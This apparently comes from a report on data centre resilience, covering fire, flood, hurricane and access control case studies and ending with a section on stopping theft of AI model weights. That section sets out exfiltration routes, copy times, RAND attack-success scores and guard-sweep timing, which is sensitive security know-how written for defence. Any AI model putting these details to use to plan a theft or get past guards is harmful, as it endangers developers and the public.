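In the fire at OVH's SBG2 data centre, detection worked well and everyone got out unhurt. But firefighters could not use large amounts of water until 115 minutes after the alarm, and the floors could resist fire for only 60 minutes. The site had no main power switch that staff could easily reach in a fire. The openings that drew in outside air for cooling also let smoke spread. Automatic sprinklers could have started without waiting for the power to go off, but OVH had not installed any automatic suppression.

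A good fire barrier can limit damage to neighbouring buildings. SBG3, which was behind a two-hour fire wall, had much less damage than SBG1, which was built from shipping containers and lost four of its 12 rooms. The wall may not fully explain the difference, because SBG3 was also larger and made of concrete. People had left some of SBG3's fire doors open as they evacuated, which weakened the barrier.

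The OVH fire took about 3.6 million websites offline. For some customers, the lack of a separate backup did more lasting harm than the lack of a fire barrier. In 2023 a court in Lille ordered OVH to compensate one customer, Bati Courtage, because OVH had kept the customer's backups in the same place as the originals. BEA-RI recommends fire-resistant walls and floors between server rooms, especially where one room backs up another.

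OVH (2022) disputed parts of the report, saying that the battery room already had two-hour walls and that firefighters had two hydrants rather than one. Two-hour walls around the batteries would not have contained the fire in the inverter room, so BEA-RI wants both rooms to meet the same standard. It is also unclear whether a second hydrant would have changed much, since the power was still on and the fireboat could pump more than 15 times as much water as the first hydrant.

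OVH decided to raise its standard fire resistance from 60 to 120 minutes, install automatic suppression at every site, fit fire dampers and add remote power switches for each zone. Walls rated for 120 minutes would have lasted only five minutes longer than the 2021 delay, so the switches may matter as much as the walls. The new Strasbourg building, SBG5, keeps its batteries outside in fire-rated containers, according to Techzine's *OVH opens fire-fortified datacenter at the site of its 2021 fire*.

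### Daejeon, 2025

The Daejeon fire started during work to make the building safer. The data centre, run by South Korea's National Information Resources Service, opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in the basement, but the agency later put batteries in the server rooms. After a battery fire at another company's data centre in 2022 disrupted Kakao, the country's main messaging service, the agency decided to move the batteries back to the basement.

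Sparks from a battery started the fire on the fifth floor at about 20:15 on 26 September 2025. Two days later, an official told The Korea Times (2025) that the workers had shut off the power first. The state auditor later found that they had not fully disconnected the battery racks or properly insulated the cable ends, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). The work had passed through subcontractors to two firms that were not registered to do electrical work. Asia Economy's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert* reported that the batteries were also past their recommended ten-year life, though the auditor blamed the work.

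The gas system discharged but had no effect on the batteries, according to Asia Economy's *Financial Services Restored*. Staff did not cut the room's power before firefighters arrived, and asked them not to use water. The timings are in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by a government committee, 국가인공지능전략위원회, for rebuilding the state's computer systems. The room lost power at 23:02, nearly three hours after the fire started, and the whole centre had shut down by 06:20. The fire was out at 18:00.

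According to Lee Jung-joo (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, the fire directly damaged 96 systems, but all 709 at the centre stopped. Staff began restarting systems two days after the fire, once they had repaired the cooling on the second to fourth floors. Another room on the fifth floor needed dust removed and had no power until 11 October. Full recovery took 95 days.

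The agency put the damage at 59.7 billion won, while an analysis for the auditor that included social costs put it at 351.1 billion won (about $261 million), according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The higher figure better reflects what the shutdown cost the country, though social costs are hard to estimate.

No fire wall separated the batteries from the servers. The strategy committee found that none of the agency's systems had a duplicate already running at a second site. In March 2024 one government body had asked for a recovery site for its most important systems, but the agency refused until it had settled its policy. Some data had no copy at all, and civil servants lost 858 terabytes of work files stored on a shared service called G-Drive.

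An AI developer can more easily avoid that kind of loss, because copying a 10-terabyte checkpoint to another site takes about 13 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The developer then has to guard the second copy against theft too, and the copy does not replace a hall full of burnt accelerators.

Since February 2026, South Korean rules for public data centres have required fire walls between batteries and computers, limits on battery age, and gaps between batteries. Read literally, the rules appear to rule out batteries inside racks. In June 2025, before the rules took effect, nearly 70 percent of the facilities running the government's two most important classes of system had no separate battery room.

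### Fires in 2026

Less is known about a fire at STT Delhi 2, a data centre in New Delhi. The fire became public in early June 2026, and ServerNews' *Пожар из-за литиевых АКБ в индийском ЦОД STT GDC нанёс масштабный ущерб* (2026) gives lithium batteries as the provisional cause. Google had to switch off network equipment and had not fully restored its service by late June. Another customer, the SIM-card company Matrix Cellular, was struggling to recover 20 years of data, so it probably had no complete copy elsewhere. Without a detailed investigation, outsiders cannot tell which barrier failed. The site's capacity was only 1.1 megawatts, enough for about nine of the densest AI racks, so a data centre's size is a poor guide to how many customers a fire can affect.

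A public register lists eight data centre fires and power failures worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 by mid-October 2026, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026). The rise may partly reflect more data centres and better reporting, and the totals do not separate fires from power failures.

### Doors during an alarm

Building codes require people to be able to escape, even from rooms that hold secrets, so a fire alarm can open zones that access control normally keeps shut. The Missouri guideline says that a computer room should have two doors, since a windowless room with only one probably breaks the fire code.

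A fail-safe lock unlocks when its power goes off. A fail-secure lock stays locked from the outside, but on an escape route people must still be able to open the door from the inside, usually with a mechanical handle. Because fail-secure locks let people out without letting others in, they remove much of the conflict between fire safety and security. They do not suit every door, because some codes require stairwell doors to unlock from the stairs so that people can return to a floor if the stairs fill with smoke.

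| Door | Normal operation | Power loss | Fire alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe lock | Badge opens it | Unlocked from both sides | Usually unlocked from both sides |
| Fail-secure lock with inside handle | Badge needed to enter, handle to leave | Badge or key needed to enter, handle to leave | Same, unless the code requires entry |
| Delayed-egress door | Opens about 15 seconds after someone pushes it | Opens at once | Opens at once |
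| Access control vestibule on an escape route | Only one door opens at a time | Both doors allow exit | Both doors allow exit |

Delayed egress keeps an emergency exit locked for a short time after someone tries to open it when there is no fire alarm, so that guards can check a camera or reach the door. US codes allow it only in some types of building and require the delay to end as soon as sprinklers or fire detectors activate. It therefore helps against theft during normal operation but not during an evacuation.

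Doors unlocked for a fire evacuation no longer delay intruders, so guards are less likely to reach an intruder in time. But an evacuation does not require unlocked racks, and operators can keep rack locks, cameras and limits on outgoing data working during an alarm.

A staged fire alarm could open doors, distract guards and send many people out without a search. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of model weights during a staged alarm. Guards have to treat every alarm as real until they have checked it, because ignoring a real fire could kill someone. The operator can limit the security risk by unlocking only the doors on escape routes, sending guards to watch the exits, and putting the assembly point inside the site fence, provided people can move further away if smoke reaches them. The fence and gate then partly replace exit screening.

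At the assembly point, staff do a muster check, comparing the people present with those the access system lists as inside. If the list has 58 names and only 57 people have arrived, the missing person may be trapped, may have left by another exit, or may have stayed behind on purpose. Firefighters need to know immediately, because they may have to search for that person. If people often follow each other through doors without badging, the list will be wrong, and firefighters can end up searching a burning room for someone who has already left.

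After a false alarm, guards have to secure the building again before work resumes. They lock the outer doors first, then search each zone for people and unfamiliar devices, and check the racks and tamper-evident seals. Staff then return through the vestibules one at a time. The access system needs a reset, because anti-passback software may otherwise reject everyone who left without using a badge. Someone should then review the video and rack logs from the period when the doors were open.

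### Letting the fire service in

Strict access rules can keep safety inspectors out of a data centre. The Korea Times reported that the National Fire Agency planned to inspect the Daejeon centre five months before the fire, but an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone. The fire service could have learned what was inside from an inspection, though it might not have prevented the contractors' mistakes. The fire service's record of the building did not mention its lithium batteries. Crews took 54 minutes after setting out to learn that the batteries were in the same room as servers, according to a lawmaker, Kim Seonghoe, quoted in Asia Economy.

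Escorting two inspectors through a Red Zone on a planned visit is far easier than escorting dozens of firefighters during a fire. OVH invited local fire services to all its sites after the Strasbourg fire and finished the visits within four months. Guards can also keep an up-to-date plan at the gate that shows power switches, batteries and water supplies, but not which racks hold model weights.

During a fire, fire crews cannot wait for vetting or a second authorised person. Staff can record who enters and escort them where it is safe, but may otherwise have to rely on cameras, if these still work. Firefighters may also break doors that would otherwise take an intruder minutes to get through, so the operator needs guards around the damaged area after they leave. Salvage crews should handle burnt drives like any other failed drives.

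## Controls against flood and hurricane

River floods, storm surges and hurricane winds come from outside and can affect every room at once, so operators rely mainly on external controls such as high ground, drains, flood walls and a strong building shell. If these failed, few interior doors could hold back the water, because water a metre deep pushes on a metre-wide door with a force equal to the weight of about 500 kilograms. Interior controls still matter because the layout determines which equipment gets wet first, and some damaging leaks start inside the building.

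### Site level, drains and barriers

The 100-year flood level is the height that water has a 1 percent chance of reaching in any year. Floods can reach it in consecutive years. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. The 500-year level has a yearly chance of 0.2 percent, so the chance over 30 years is 1 − 0.998³⁰, or about 6 percent.

The formula holds only if the yearly chance stays constant, but a warmer climate and new paving upstream can raise it. The 500-year level is a rough estimate, since no river has 500 years of gauge readings. A 2023 supplement to ASCE 7, the main American standard for loads on buildings, raised the design flood for ordinary buildings from the 100-year to the 500-year flood, though local governments are slow to adopt such changes into their codes.

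An operator who can't find high ground can raise the site with earth. Raising a four-hectare building plot by one metre takes 40,000 cubic metres, which costs $1.2 million at $30 a cubic metre. This is probably less than the price of one dense AI rack. The substation and the access road need raising too, or a flood may cut off power and access even if the building stays dry.

Rain can flood a site that is far from any river. Carrier Management (2026) reports an MSCI Institute finding that rain is the main flood threat to UK data centres meant for training large AI models. Roofs and car parks don't absorb water, so 100 millimetres of rain on a four-hectare roof sends 4,000 cubic metres into the drains. Operators dig ponds to hold the runoff, and fit non-return valves so that water from a full sewer can't flow back into the building.

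A flood wall around the site also keeps rain in, so the operator needs pumps inside it, with their own backup power. Cable ducts under the wall need watertight seals. Removable barriers are cheaper than permanent walls, but they work only if a trained crew puts them up in time. Tampa General Hospital in Florida stayed dry behind a removable barrier when Hurricane Helene raised the water in Tampa Bay in September 2024.

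Good design helps more at some sites than at others, according to XDI's *2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* (2026). XDI, a company that sells climate-risk data, modelled 2,595 planned data centres and counted a site as high risk if the expected yearly damage was at least 1 percent of the building's replacement cost. In Louisiana, four of 12 planned sites were high risk with a weak design, mainly from river floods, but none were with a resilient design. In New Jersey, where the main threat was storm surge, one site in five was high risk with either design.

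These samples are small, and XDI had to use generic designs because most developers don't publish theirs. XDI also left out the value of the servers. A buyer could reasonably conclude that some Louisiana land is usable with enough engineering, and that some coastal plots may be better avoided.

### Hurricane Sandy and the height of fuel pumps

A flood can disable backup power by reaching its lowest essential part. A rooftop generator stops soon after water reaches its fuel pump, unless there is a separate fuel tank on an upper floor. Switchgear, which routes electricity around the building, is just as essential and is often in the basement because it is heavy.

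Hurricane Sandy exposed the weakness of storing generator fuel in basements when it hit Manhattan on 29 October 2012. New York had restricted the storage of fuel high in buildings after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so many data centres had generators upstairs and diesel in the basement. The rule made sense for fire safety but left the fuel vulnerable to flooding. The electricity company began shutting down parts of the grid at about 7 p.m., before the surge arrived. The generators started as planned, but floodwater entered the buildings at around 9 p.m.

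In 2012, a flood left about a metre of water in the lobby of 75 Broad Street and disabled the hosting company Internap's fuel tank and both of its fuel pumps, including the spare, which stood in the same floodwater. Data Center Dynamics reported that Internap's generators on the mezzanine still worked but had fuel for seven hours at most, and that the company evacuated the site.

Another company in the building, Peer 1, had a small tank beside its generator on the 18th floor. Staff and customers kept Peer 1 online by carrying diesel up the stairs in five-gallon containers for 60 hours. Its data centre used 400 kilowatts, so the generator needed roughly five containers an hour. Three of today's densest AI racks use about as much power, so people could not carry enough fuel for an AI campus.

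Data Center Knowledge's *After Sandy* (2012) reports that Datagram, a nearby internet provider, lost its pumps, fuel tanks and key switchgear in two flooded basement levels. IEEE Spectrum repeated early press reports that the flood had knocked out the generators themselves. Datagram's founder, Alex Reppen, later spoke to Data Center Dynamics and instead blamed the fuel system and the building's main power cable. The surge tore the tanks from their bolts. Datagram then had to run a new cable up 25 storeys and depended on diesel for three months.

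Reppen said that many Manhattan data centres with older rooftop tanks had kept running. Data Center Dynamics reported that Datagram planned to put extra pumps and fuel storage on its mezzanine, 65 feet above the street. Where fire rules forbid that, an operator can put submersible pumps in a watertight basement room and keep a small tank upstairs with enough fuel for the hours it takes to repair the pumps.

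### Wind, debris and the roof

Wind pressure grows with the square of wind speed, so a 150 mph wind exerts 56 percent more pressure than a 120 mph wind. ASCE 7 sets the design speed by the building's importance. Ordinary buildings must withstand the gust expected once in 700 years, while essential buildings such as hospitals must withstand the gust expected once in 3,000 years. The chance of a stronger gust over 30 years is about 4 percent for the ordinary standard and 1 percent for the hospital standard. The owner of an AI data centre can choose the hospital standard even where the code doesn't require it.

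Buyers should not compare a design wind speed directly with a hurricane's category, because the design speed is a three-second gust and the category is based on wind speed averaged over one minute.

Flying debris can make a building fail in a wind it would otherwise withstand. If a plank breaks a large door, wind enters and pushes up on the roof while the air flowing over the top also pulls it upward. In the common American test, a machine fires a four-kilogram length of timber at the door or window at about 55 kilometres an hour, or 88 for essential buildings. Concrete walls usually pass easily, so the weak points are doors, windows and the large vents of air-cooled halls. Tents like those Meta uses may survive a strong wind, but their fabric gives little protection against debris.

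Rooftop cooling equipment needs anchors designed for the same wind as the roof. A unit that breaks loose can leave a hole above the racks and then tear the roof covering as it slides. Swiss Re's *Data centers* warns that large flat roofs and humidity-sensitive equipment make these buildings unexpectedly vulnerable to water. Putting the chillers on the ground avoids this kind of roof damage but exposes them more to flooding, so they may need raised platforms.

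### Losing the grid, roads and fibre

A building that withstands a storm may still be left without electricity, deliveries or a network connection. XDI estimated this indirect risk for a hypothetical portfolio of 138 real data centres in Europe. Including damage to the surrounding infrastructure, the regional economy and suppliers raised the expected loss of working time tenfold, to nearly 2 percent, or about a week a year. The direction of this result is more convincing than its size, which seems high for an industry that measures yearly downtime in hours. XDI also has a commercial interest in the subject.

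After a hurricane, a data centre may need its own power for days. When Hurricane Isaias hit Florida on 9 October 2026, about 950,000 customers lost electricity at the peak, and 160,000 still had none as the recovery entered its third day, according to Walton (2026) in *160K customers without power in Southeastern US*. The utility FPL said its underground lines performed eight times better than its overhead ones. A data centre can pay for a buried connection, but floods can still damage the equipment at either end, and buried faults take longer to find.

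Keeping enough fuel for several days is practical for an ordinary data centre but much less practical for a large AI campus. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt campus would need six million litres a day, or 200 tanker loads. A developer can instead save a checkpoint, stop the training run before the storm, and use the generators only for pumps, storage, network equipment and security systems. If those need 5 megawatts, one tanker load a day is enough. A site that serves users can't stop as easily, though it may be able to move their requests to another region.

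After Hurricane Sandy, some fuel sellers passed off heating fuel as generator fuel, and dirty fuel stopped one of Datagram's replacement generators. Operators should sign supply contracts with more than one company before hurricane season and test each delivery before pumping it into the main tank.

A data centre needs two fibre routes that don't share a bridge, a duct or a telephone exchange. *Hurricane Sandy Effects*, a damage survey, found that most of the roughly 300 affected Verizon exchanges kept working through the power cuts. But two key exchanges in Lower Manhattan flooded, damaging generators and fuel pumps in their basements or on the first floor. A data centre with working backup power could still have lost its connection if both its routes ran through one of those buildings.

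### Leaks inside the building

A liquid-cooled rack that draws 120 kilowatts needs about 170 litres of coolant a minute if the coolant warms by 10°C as it passes through. At that rate, a detached hose could spill 1,700 litres in ten minutes, but only 85 litres if a valve closes within 30 seconds. The operator can also limit the spill by giving each group of racks its own loop with a small volume of liquid.

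Leak detection often uses a cable that runs along the floor or under a pipe and sounds an alarm when water touches it. Better versions also show where the water is along the cable. Pressure and flow sensors can detect a burst faster, but they may miss a slow drip. An automatic valve that shuts off coolant should also cut power to the rack, because the chips overheat within seconds without coolant. Some operators prefer to have a person confirm small leaks before the valve closes, since a faulty sensor could otherwise stop a training run.

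Drip trays catch water from a pipe or a ceiling and carry it to a drain. They suit small leaks, since a burst pipe can fill a tray faster than the drain empties it. Water pipes are safer in corridors than above electrical rooms. Raised thresholds and sealed floors can then keep a spill out of those rooms, and a floor drain carries the water away. Sprinkler water needs the same drainage.

### Paris, April 2023

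A water leak in a Paris data centre caused one of Google's worst cloud outages. Google was a tenant in the building, which Global Switch owned and operated (The Stack, 2023), and the leak started in a part that Google did not occupy. ITPro's *Google Cloud deep into second day of fire and flood* initially attributed the leak to failed air conditioning. In an incident report published two months later, Google Cloud (2023) said that a water pipe in the cooling system had leaked on the floor above.

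| Paris time, 26 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:46 | Water starts leaking above Google's equipment |
| 02:31 | Google's engineers learn of a possible problem |
| 03:37 | They decide to power down the affected cluster of servers |
| 04:14 | Detectors find smoke in the building |
| 04:42 | The cluster is off |
| 04:45 | Someone calls the fire brigade |
| 05:08 | Google learns that a battery room has flooded and caught fire |
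| 07:45 | The fire suppression system runs out of water |
| 08:04 | An emergency shutdown of the whole building begins |
| 13:11 | The fire is reportedly out |
| 20:00 | The risk of re-ignition ends |

Google also says that the fire took nearly 16 hours to extinguish, although its timeline shows the fire out after about nine. The longer figure matches the timeline if it is counted from the first smoke to the end of the re-ignition risk.

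External controls were irrelevant because the pipe was inside the building. Google could have been warned 45 minutes earlier, and it took another 66 minutes to decide on the shutdown. By then, water may already have been reaching the battery room on a lower floor. Google did not learn of this until almost an hour after the smoke alarm. A leak sensor in that room, connected to both the landlord's and the tenant's control rooms, might have prevented the fire if someone had closed the right valve quickly. Google does not say whether the room had one.

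The leak directly disabled 58 percent of the virtual machines in one of the region's three zones. The outage spread beyond that zone because many services depended on a database with three copies, and Google had mistakenly put two of them in this building instead of keeping each in a separate one. When the building lost power, services failed across the region, and parts of Google's management console failed worldwide.

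Google recovered all the customer data, but only after cleaners had taken the racks apart, removed soot and water, and reassembled them. It then scrapped the cluster. Google promised a water risk analysis of every data centre it uses and said it would consider drip trays in multi-storey buildings with water overhead. The lesson for tenants is to ask, before signing a lease, which pipes run above their rooms and above the landlord's battery rooms.

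### Recent storms and the new AI campuses

The hurricanes of 2024 did much of their damage by disrupting utilities, including far from the coast. In July, Beryl, only a Category 1 storm, cut power to more than two million customers around Houston, some for over a week. In September, Helene's floods wrecked the water system of Asheville, North Carolina, about 650 metres above sea level, and took a federal climate data centre there offline. An operator that chose Asheville to avoid storm surge would still have needed another source of cooling water.

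The next two seasons were unusually quiet for the mainland United States. No hurricane made landfall there in 2025, for the first time in ten years, according to NOAA (2025), the US weather and ocean agency. In 2026 the Atlantic produced only one hurricane, Isaias, compared with seven in an average year (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm, flooded roads and brought down trees (Bates, Megnien and colleagues, *Hundreds of thousands without power after Isaias slams the Florida Panhandle*, 2026).

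No hurricane has hit Louisiana since Meta announced its campus there in December 2024. Meta, Amazon and two other developers now have AI sites worth more than $81.6 billion under construction in the state (Barnes, 2026, *Four data centers are rising at once in Louisiana*). Meta's site in Richland Parish is more than 200 kilometres from the Gulf, too far inland for storm surge. The larger threats there are rain, river flooding and a damaged grid. A storm that dropped 250 millimetres of rain on the site's 2,250 acres would leave 2.3 million cubic metres of water to drain away.

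Cyclone Arnab hit Andhra Pradesh, on India's east coast, on 28 October 2026, killing three people and flooding about 200,000 acres of cropland, according to Associated Press' *Cyclone Arnab hits India's data-center coast* (2026). The storm's path included Visakhapatnam, where Google had recently broken ground on a $15 billion AI hub and plans to land several undersea cables. The data centres on that coast were at an early stage, so the storm could do far less damage to them than a similar one might in a few years, and their builders still have time to raise floors and move pumps.

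Developers who move inland to avoid hurricanes face tornadoes and hail instead. Swiss Re estimates that about 40 percent of US data centre capacity could sit in areas with significant tornado activity. *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge*, published by Risk & Insurance, reports that severe weather has been the leading cause of loss for three years among the US data centres that Zurich insures during construction, and that a tornado at one site was among the main causes in 2025. A half-built hall is vulnerable because it has loose materials and an unfinished roof. Swiss Re estimates that installing the chips roughly doubles a campus's value, so developers have good reason to finish the roof and drains first.

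Estimates of exposure vary mainly because they define it differently. XDI rates about 6 percent of planned data centres worldwide as high risk even with weak designs. First Street's *79% of Global Data Center Capacity Faces Elevated Climate Risk* (2026) also includes drought and covers whole markets. In *Most AI Data Centers Planned in Areas with High Natural Disaster Risk*, O'Rourke (2026) reports that the insurer MS Amlin found that 56 percent of 670 planned or unfinished US projects are in highly exposed states. State-level figures count a hilltop and a flood plain in the same state equally, so a developer learns more from a survey of the actual plot.

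### Guards and access during a storm

A hurricane can disable several security controls at once. Guards may have to evacuate, trees can fall on fences, and outdoor sensors can lose power or give constant false alarms in the wind. Few intruders will travel during the storm, so the risk is probably greater in the following days, when the roads have reopened but the fence is still down. A spy might also get in by posing as one of the many unfamiliar repair workers.

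In the earlier worked example, the fence and door sensors gave a 0.92 chance of interrupting an outsider. If the fence sensor fails, the simplified formula puts that chance at 0.8, as long as guards can arrive within 300 seconds. If a flooded road delays them to ten minutes, the chance falls to 0. If the operator instead stations guards indoors, within 60 seconds of the racks, the vestibule and rack sensors also become useful and the chance rises to 0.99. Moving guards indoors before the storm can matter more than repairing the fence sensor quickly.

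Operators often leave a small crew behind to watch the pumps and generators. Keeping two authorised people on duty in 12-hour shifts takes at least four people, plus one or two more in case of illness or injury. The crew needs food, beds and a room above the flood level. If forecasters expect water or wind beyond what the building can withstand, everyone should leave, as Internap's staff did. The operator can then shut down the servers, lock the inner zones and keep the drives' encryption keys elsewhere.

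A small crew has fewer witnesses, and exhausted people tend to skip checks. The operator can reduce the temptation to skip them by closing every zone that nobody needs to enter, so that the two-person rule has to cover only the few zones left open.

Ordinary access rules can break down quickly in a hurricane. During Sandy in 2012, building staff and customers at Peer 1 helped carry fuel, and outside contractors came up to use the Wi-Fi because phones weren't working. Letting them in was generous and probably harmless, but at a site with frontier model weights, a spy might have walked in with them. It would be safer to put the fuel connection outside the building and the public Wi-Fi in a tent by the gate.

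Most of the preparation has to happen before anyone knows which storm is coming.

| When | Work on the site | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | Test pumps and generators under load | Vet electricians, roofers, cleaners and fuel drivers, and put them on a reserve list |
| Three days before landfall | Fill the tanks and tie down loose materials | Name the stay-behind crew and print the access lists |
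| One day before | Save a checkpoint, stop training and put up flood barriers | Lock unused zones and record the numbers on tamper-evident seals |
| During the storm | Watch pumps, leaks and fuel | Keep a handwritten entry log if the computers fail |
| First day after | Check for live wires, gas and weak floors | Open one gate, walk the perimeter, and put up temporary fencing and battery-powered cameras |
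| Following weeks | Repair and dry the building | Escort contractors, compare the paper log with the video, and cancel temporary badges |

A reserve list of vetted contractors is probably the most valuable preparation, because vetting a roofer takes weeks and a hole above the racks needs repair sooner. Some listed contractors will still be unavailable after the storm, and their replacements will not have been vetted. Guards can confirm each replacement's identity by calling the employer on a known telephone number, search the worker's tools and allow work only with an escort. If there aren't enough escorts, the operator should repair fewer places at a time.

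Electronic locks, like the pumps, need backup power. Guards also need mechanical keys, stored in numbered sealed bags, for doors that stay locked when that power runs out. The access system should keep a copy of its access lists on site, because a cut fibre could otherwise leave guards unable to tell which badges are valid.

Cleaning up after a flood is a particular problem, as Google's experience in Paris shows. Outside workers spend days close to the drives while they dry and dismantle wet racks, and many sensors and cameras may still be off. An operator with protected model weights can have its own technicians remove and count the drives before the cleaners start, then store the drives in a locked room until the racks are dry.

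## Protecting model weights from theft

Locking up the drives before a clean-up crew arrives after a flood closes one route for stealing model weights. Most thieves would use other routes, and some would copy the weights over the network from another country, which a fence would not stop.

### Routes out of the building

RAND's 2024 report on model weights lists 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribery. Most are steps towards a theft. For example, an attacker might bribe an employee for a password, use it to log in, and send the weights out over the internet. However the attack starts, the weights have to leave by one of a few routes, and each route needs different controls.

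| Route | External controls | Internal physical controls | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | None | Physical cap on outgoing data | Limits on who can read the weights, traffic monitoring |
| Removable media | Search at the gate, which may miss a small drive | Device bans, blocked ports, exit screening | Encryption |
| Stolen servers or drives | Fence, gate and guards | Rack locks, asset tracking, exit screening | Encryption |
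| Leaked signals | Distance from public areas | Shielded racks, filtered power lines | Chips designed to leak less |
| An insider's help | Gate search only, as the insider has a pass | Two-person rule, rack logs, exit screening | Vetting, narrow software permissions |
| A copy kept elsewhere | None at this site | None at this site | Fewer copies, equal protection for each |

Stolen weights can leave a data centre's network by more than one route. IAPS distinguishes the main network from the management network, which technicians use to monitor and restart servers remotely, and from covert channels, which carry data by means not designed for that purpose. An operator that monitors only the main internet connection could miss a copy of the weights leaving through the management network.

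An insider still has to send or carry the weights out by the same routes as an outsider. Insider help has its own row in the table because many of the guards and locks that stop a stranger will let an insider through.

Leaked signals are probably too slow to carry a whole model. According to RAND, many experts consider stealing one this way infeasible, but a signal could reveal the key to an encrypted copy that the thief already has. A 256-bit key is about 60 billion times smaller than two terabytes of weights. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, but independent researchers have trouble checking this because manufacturers keep the designs secret.

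Encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive but is less effective on a running server, which normally has to decrypt them before use and so holds a readable copy in memory.

A rival can also send a model many questions and train another model to imitate the answers. No weights leave the building, so physical controls can't prevent this.

### How likely physical attacks are to succeed

RAND asked experts how likely a single operation using each method would be to succeed. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The last two rows are for comparison.

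| Method | Amateurs | Opportunistic professionals | Crime syndicates and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a sensitive system in person | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reaching a device kept elsewhere, such as a laptop | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading electronic locks, cameras or alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
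| Penetrating tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Break-in by armed attackers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizure of the site by soldiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For these scores, RAND assumed a poorly protected victim, an average technology company at SL1, except where a method targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware. RAND also counted any attack that brought the thief closer to the weights as a success. The score of 4 for an armed break-in therefore doesn't mean that a state would probably get the weights out of a Red Zone by force.

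The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to try. RAND says a military takeover would not be too difficult for a state but would probably provoke significant retaliation, which may explain its low score. A government faces less retaliation for seizing a building on its own soil. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centres across the country. Developers that put weights in foreign data centres have to consider seizure by the host government as well as theft by burglars and spies.

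Top-priority state operations are rated more likely to succeed against devices kept elsewhere than against systems in a guarded building. An employee may leave a laptop in a hotel room or hand it over at a border. RAND's SL2 requires weights to stay on servers and never on laptops, so a stolen laptop would not contain them. A stronger fence at the data centre would not protect weights stored on a laptop elsewhere.

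Even a low score can be worrying if the attacker can keep trying. An attacker with a 30 percent chance of success on each of five independent attempts has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a developer that discovers one will probably tighten its defences, but a failed attempt may go unnoticed.

### Physical measures from SL1 to SL5

RAND's physical measures are cumulative, so each row below lists only what that level adds. The frequencies are RAND's examples rather than fixed rules.

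| Level | Added physical measures | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The guards and access checks of an ordinary cloud provider | Building entrances |
| SL2 | Guarded data centres that admit only authorised people; restricted and logged visits | Building entrances |
| SL3 | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between public areas and the machines; hourly sweeps for intruders; monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices | Inside the building |
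| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems on every route to the protected computers; a record of every entry; no phones, laptops or USB sticks nearby | Around the protected computers |
| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; supervised access for everyone; weekly inspections for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables | Beside and inside the protected computers |

Physical controls extend further inside the data centre at higher security levels (SLs), which are designed to stop more capable attackers. At SL1 and SL2, the controls mostly restrict who enters the building. At SL3, guards also search for unauthorised people and devices already inside. By SL5, even authorised staff work under supervision, and inspectors check the machines for changes.

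Guarding also increases, from a cloud provider's ordinary guards to several armed ones, but the extra guards protect the area around the weights rather than the edge of the site. RAND's physical measures include no fence or vehicle barrier at any level. At SL5, RAND does call for protection equivalent to that for top-secret US intelligence, which may include some external layers. The emphasis on the interior makes sense for a report about theft, since a truck bomb could damage a data hall without giving the attackers a copy of the model.

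Some of the details go beyond what an ordinary tenant could arrange. At SL3, the developer or a high-end security company has to run physical security, rather than the building's owner. At SL4, even two people together should not be able to reach the protected computers without further approval, so two corrupt technicians could not let each other in. RAND also wants specialists to attempt physical break-ins at SL3 and above, which would show whether the guards follow the rules.

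### How long a copy takes

A frontier model's weights could plausibly take up two terabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can send that much data in about 27 minutes. Someone at the rack would need about 33 minutes to copy it to a drive that writes one gigabyte per second.

A thief may not need the weights at full precision. RAND points out that models still work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the rounded copy is a quarter of the size.

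| Way out | Full copy, 2 terabytes | Rounded copy, 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Network at 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Drive at 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Network capped at 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

A cap on outgoing data makes device bans, blocked ports and exit screening more important, because a thief who can no longer use the network has a much stronger reason to enter the building or recruit someone who works there. Without a cap, copying the weights over the network takes about as long as copying them to a drive, and the thief can do it remotely. If the cap is 1 megabit a second, copying to a drive is 8,000 times faster.

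If guards sweep the hall for intruders once an hour and a thief starts copying at a random moment, the chance that a sweep begins during a 33-minute copy is about 55 percent, and during an 8-minute copy about 14 percent. A thief who knows the timetable can start just after the guards have left, so guards should vary it. An alarm on the rack door is better if someone close by responds to it.

A cap on data sent over cables doesn't restrict a hidden radio transmitter. One that sends 50 megabits a second could transmit the full two terabytes in under four days, long before a monthly sweep would be likely to find it. Shielding and device bans reduce this risk, and a radio receiver that runs continuously could detect the transmission as it happens.

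### Caps on outgoing data

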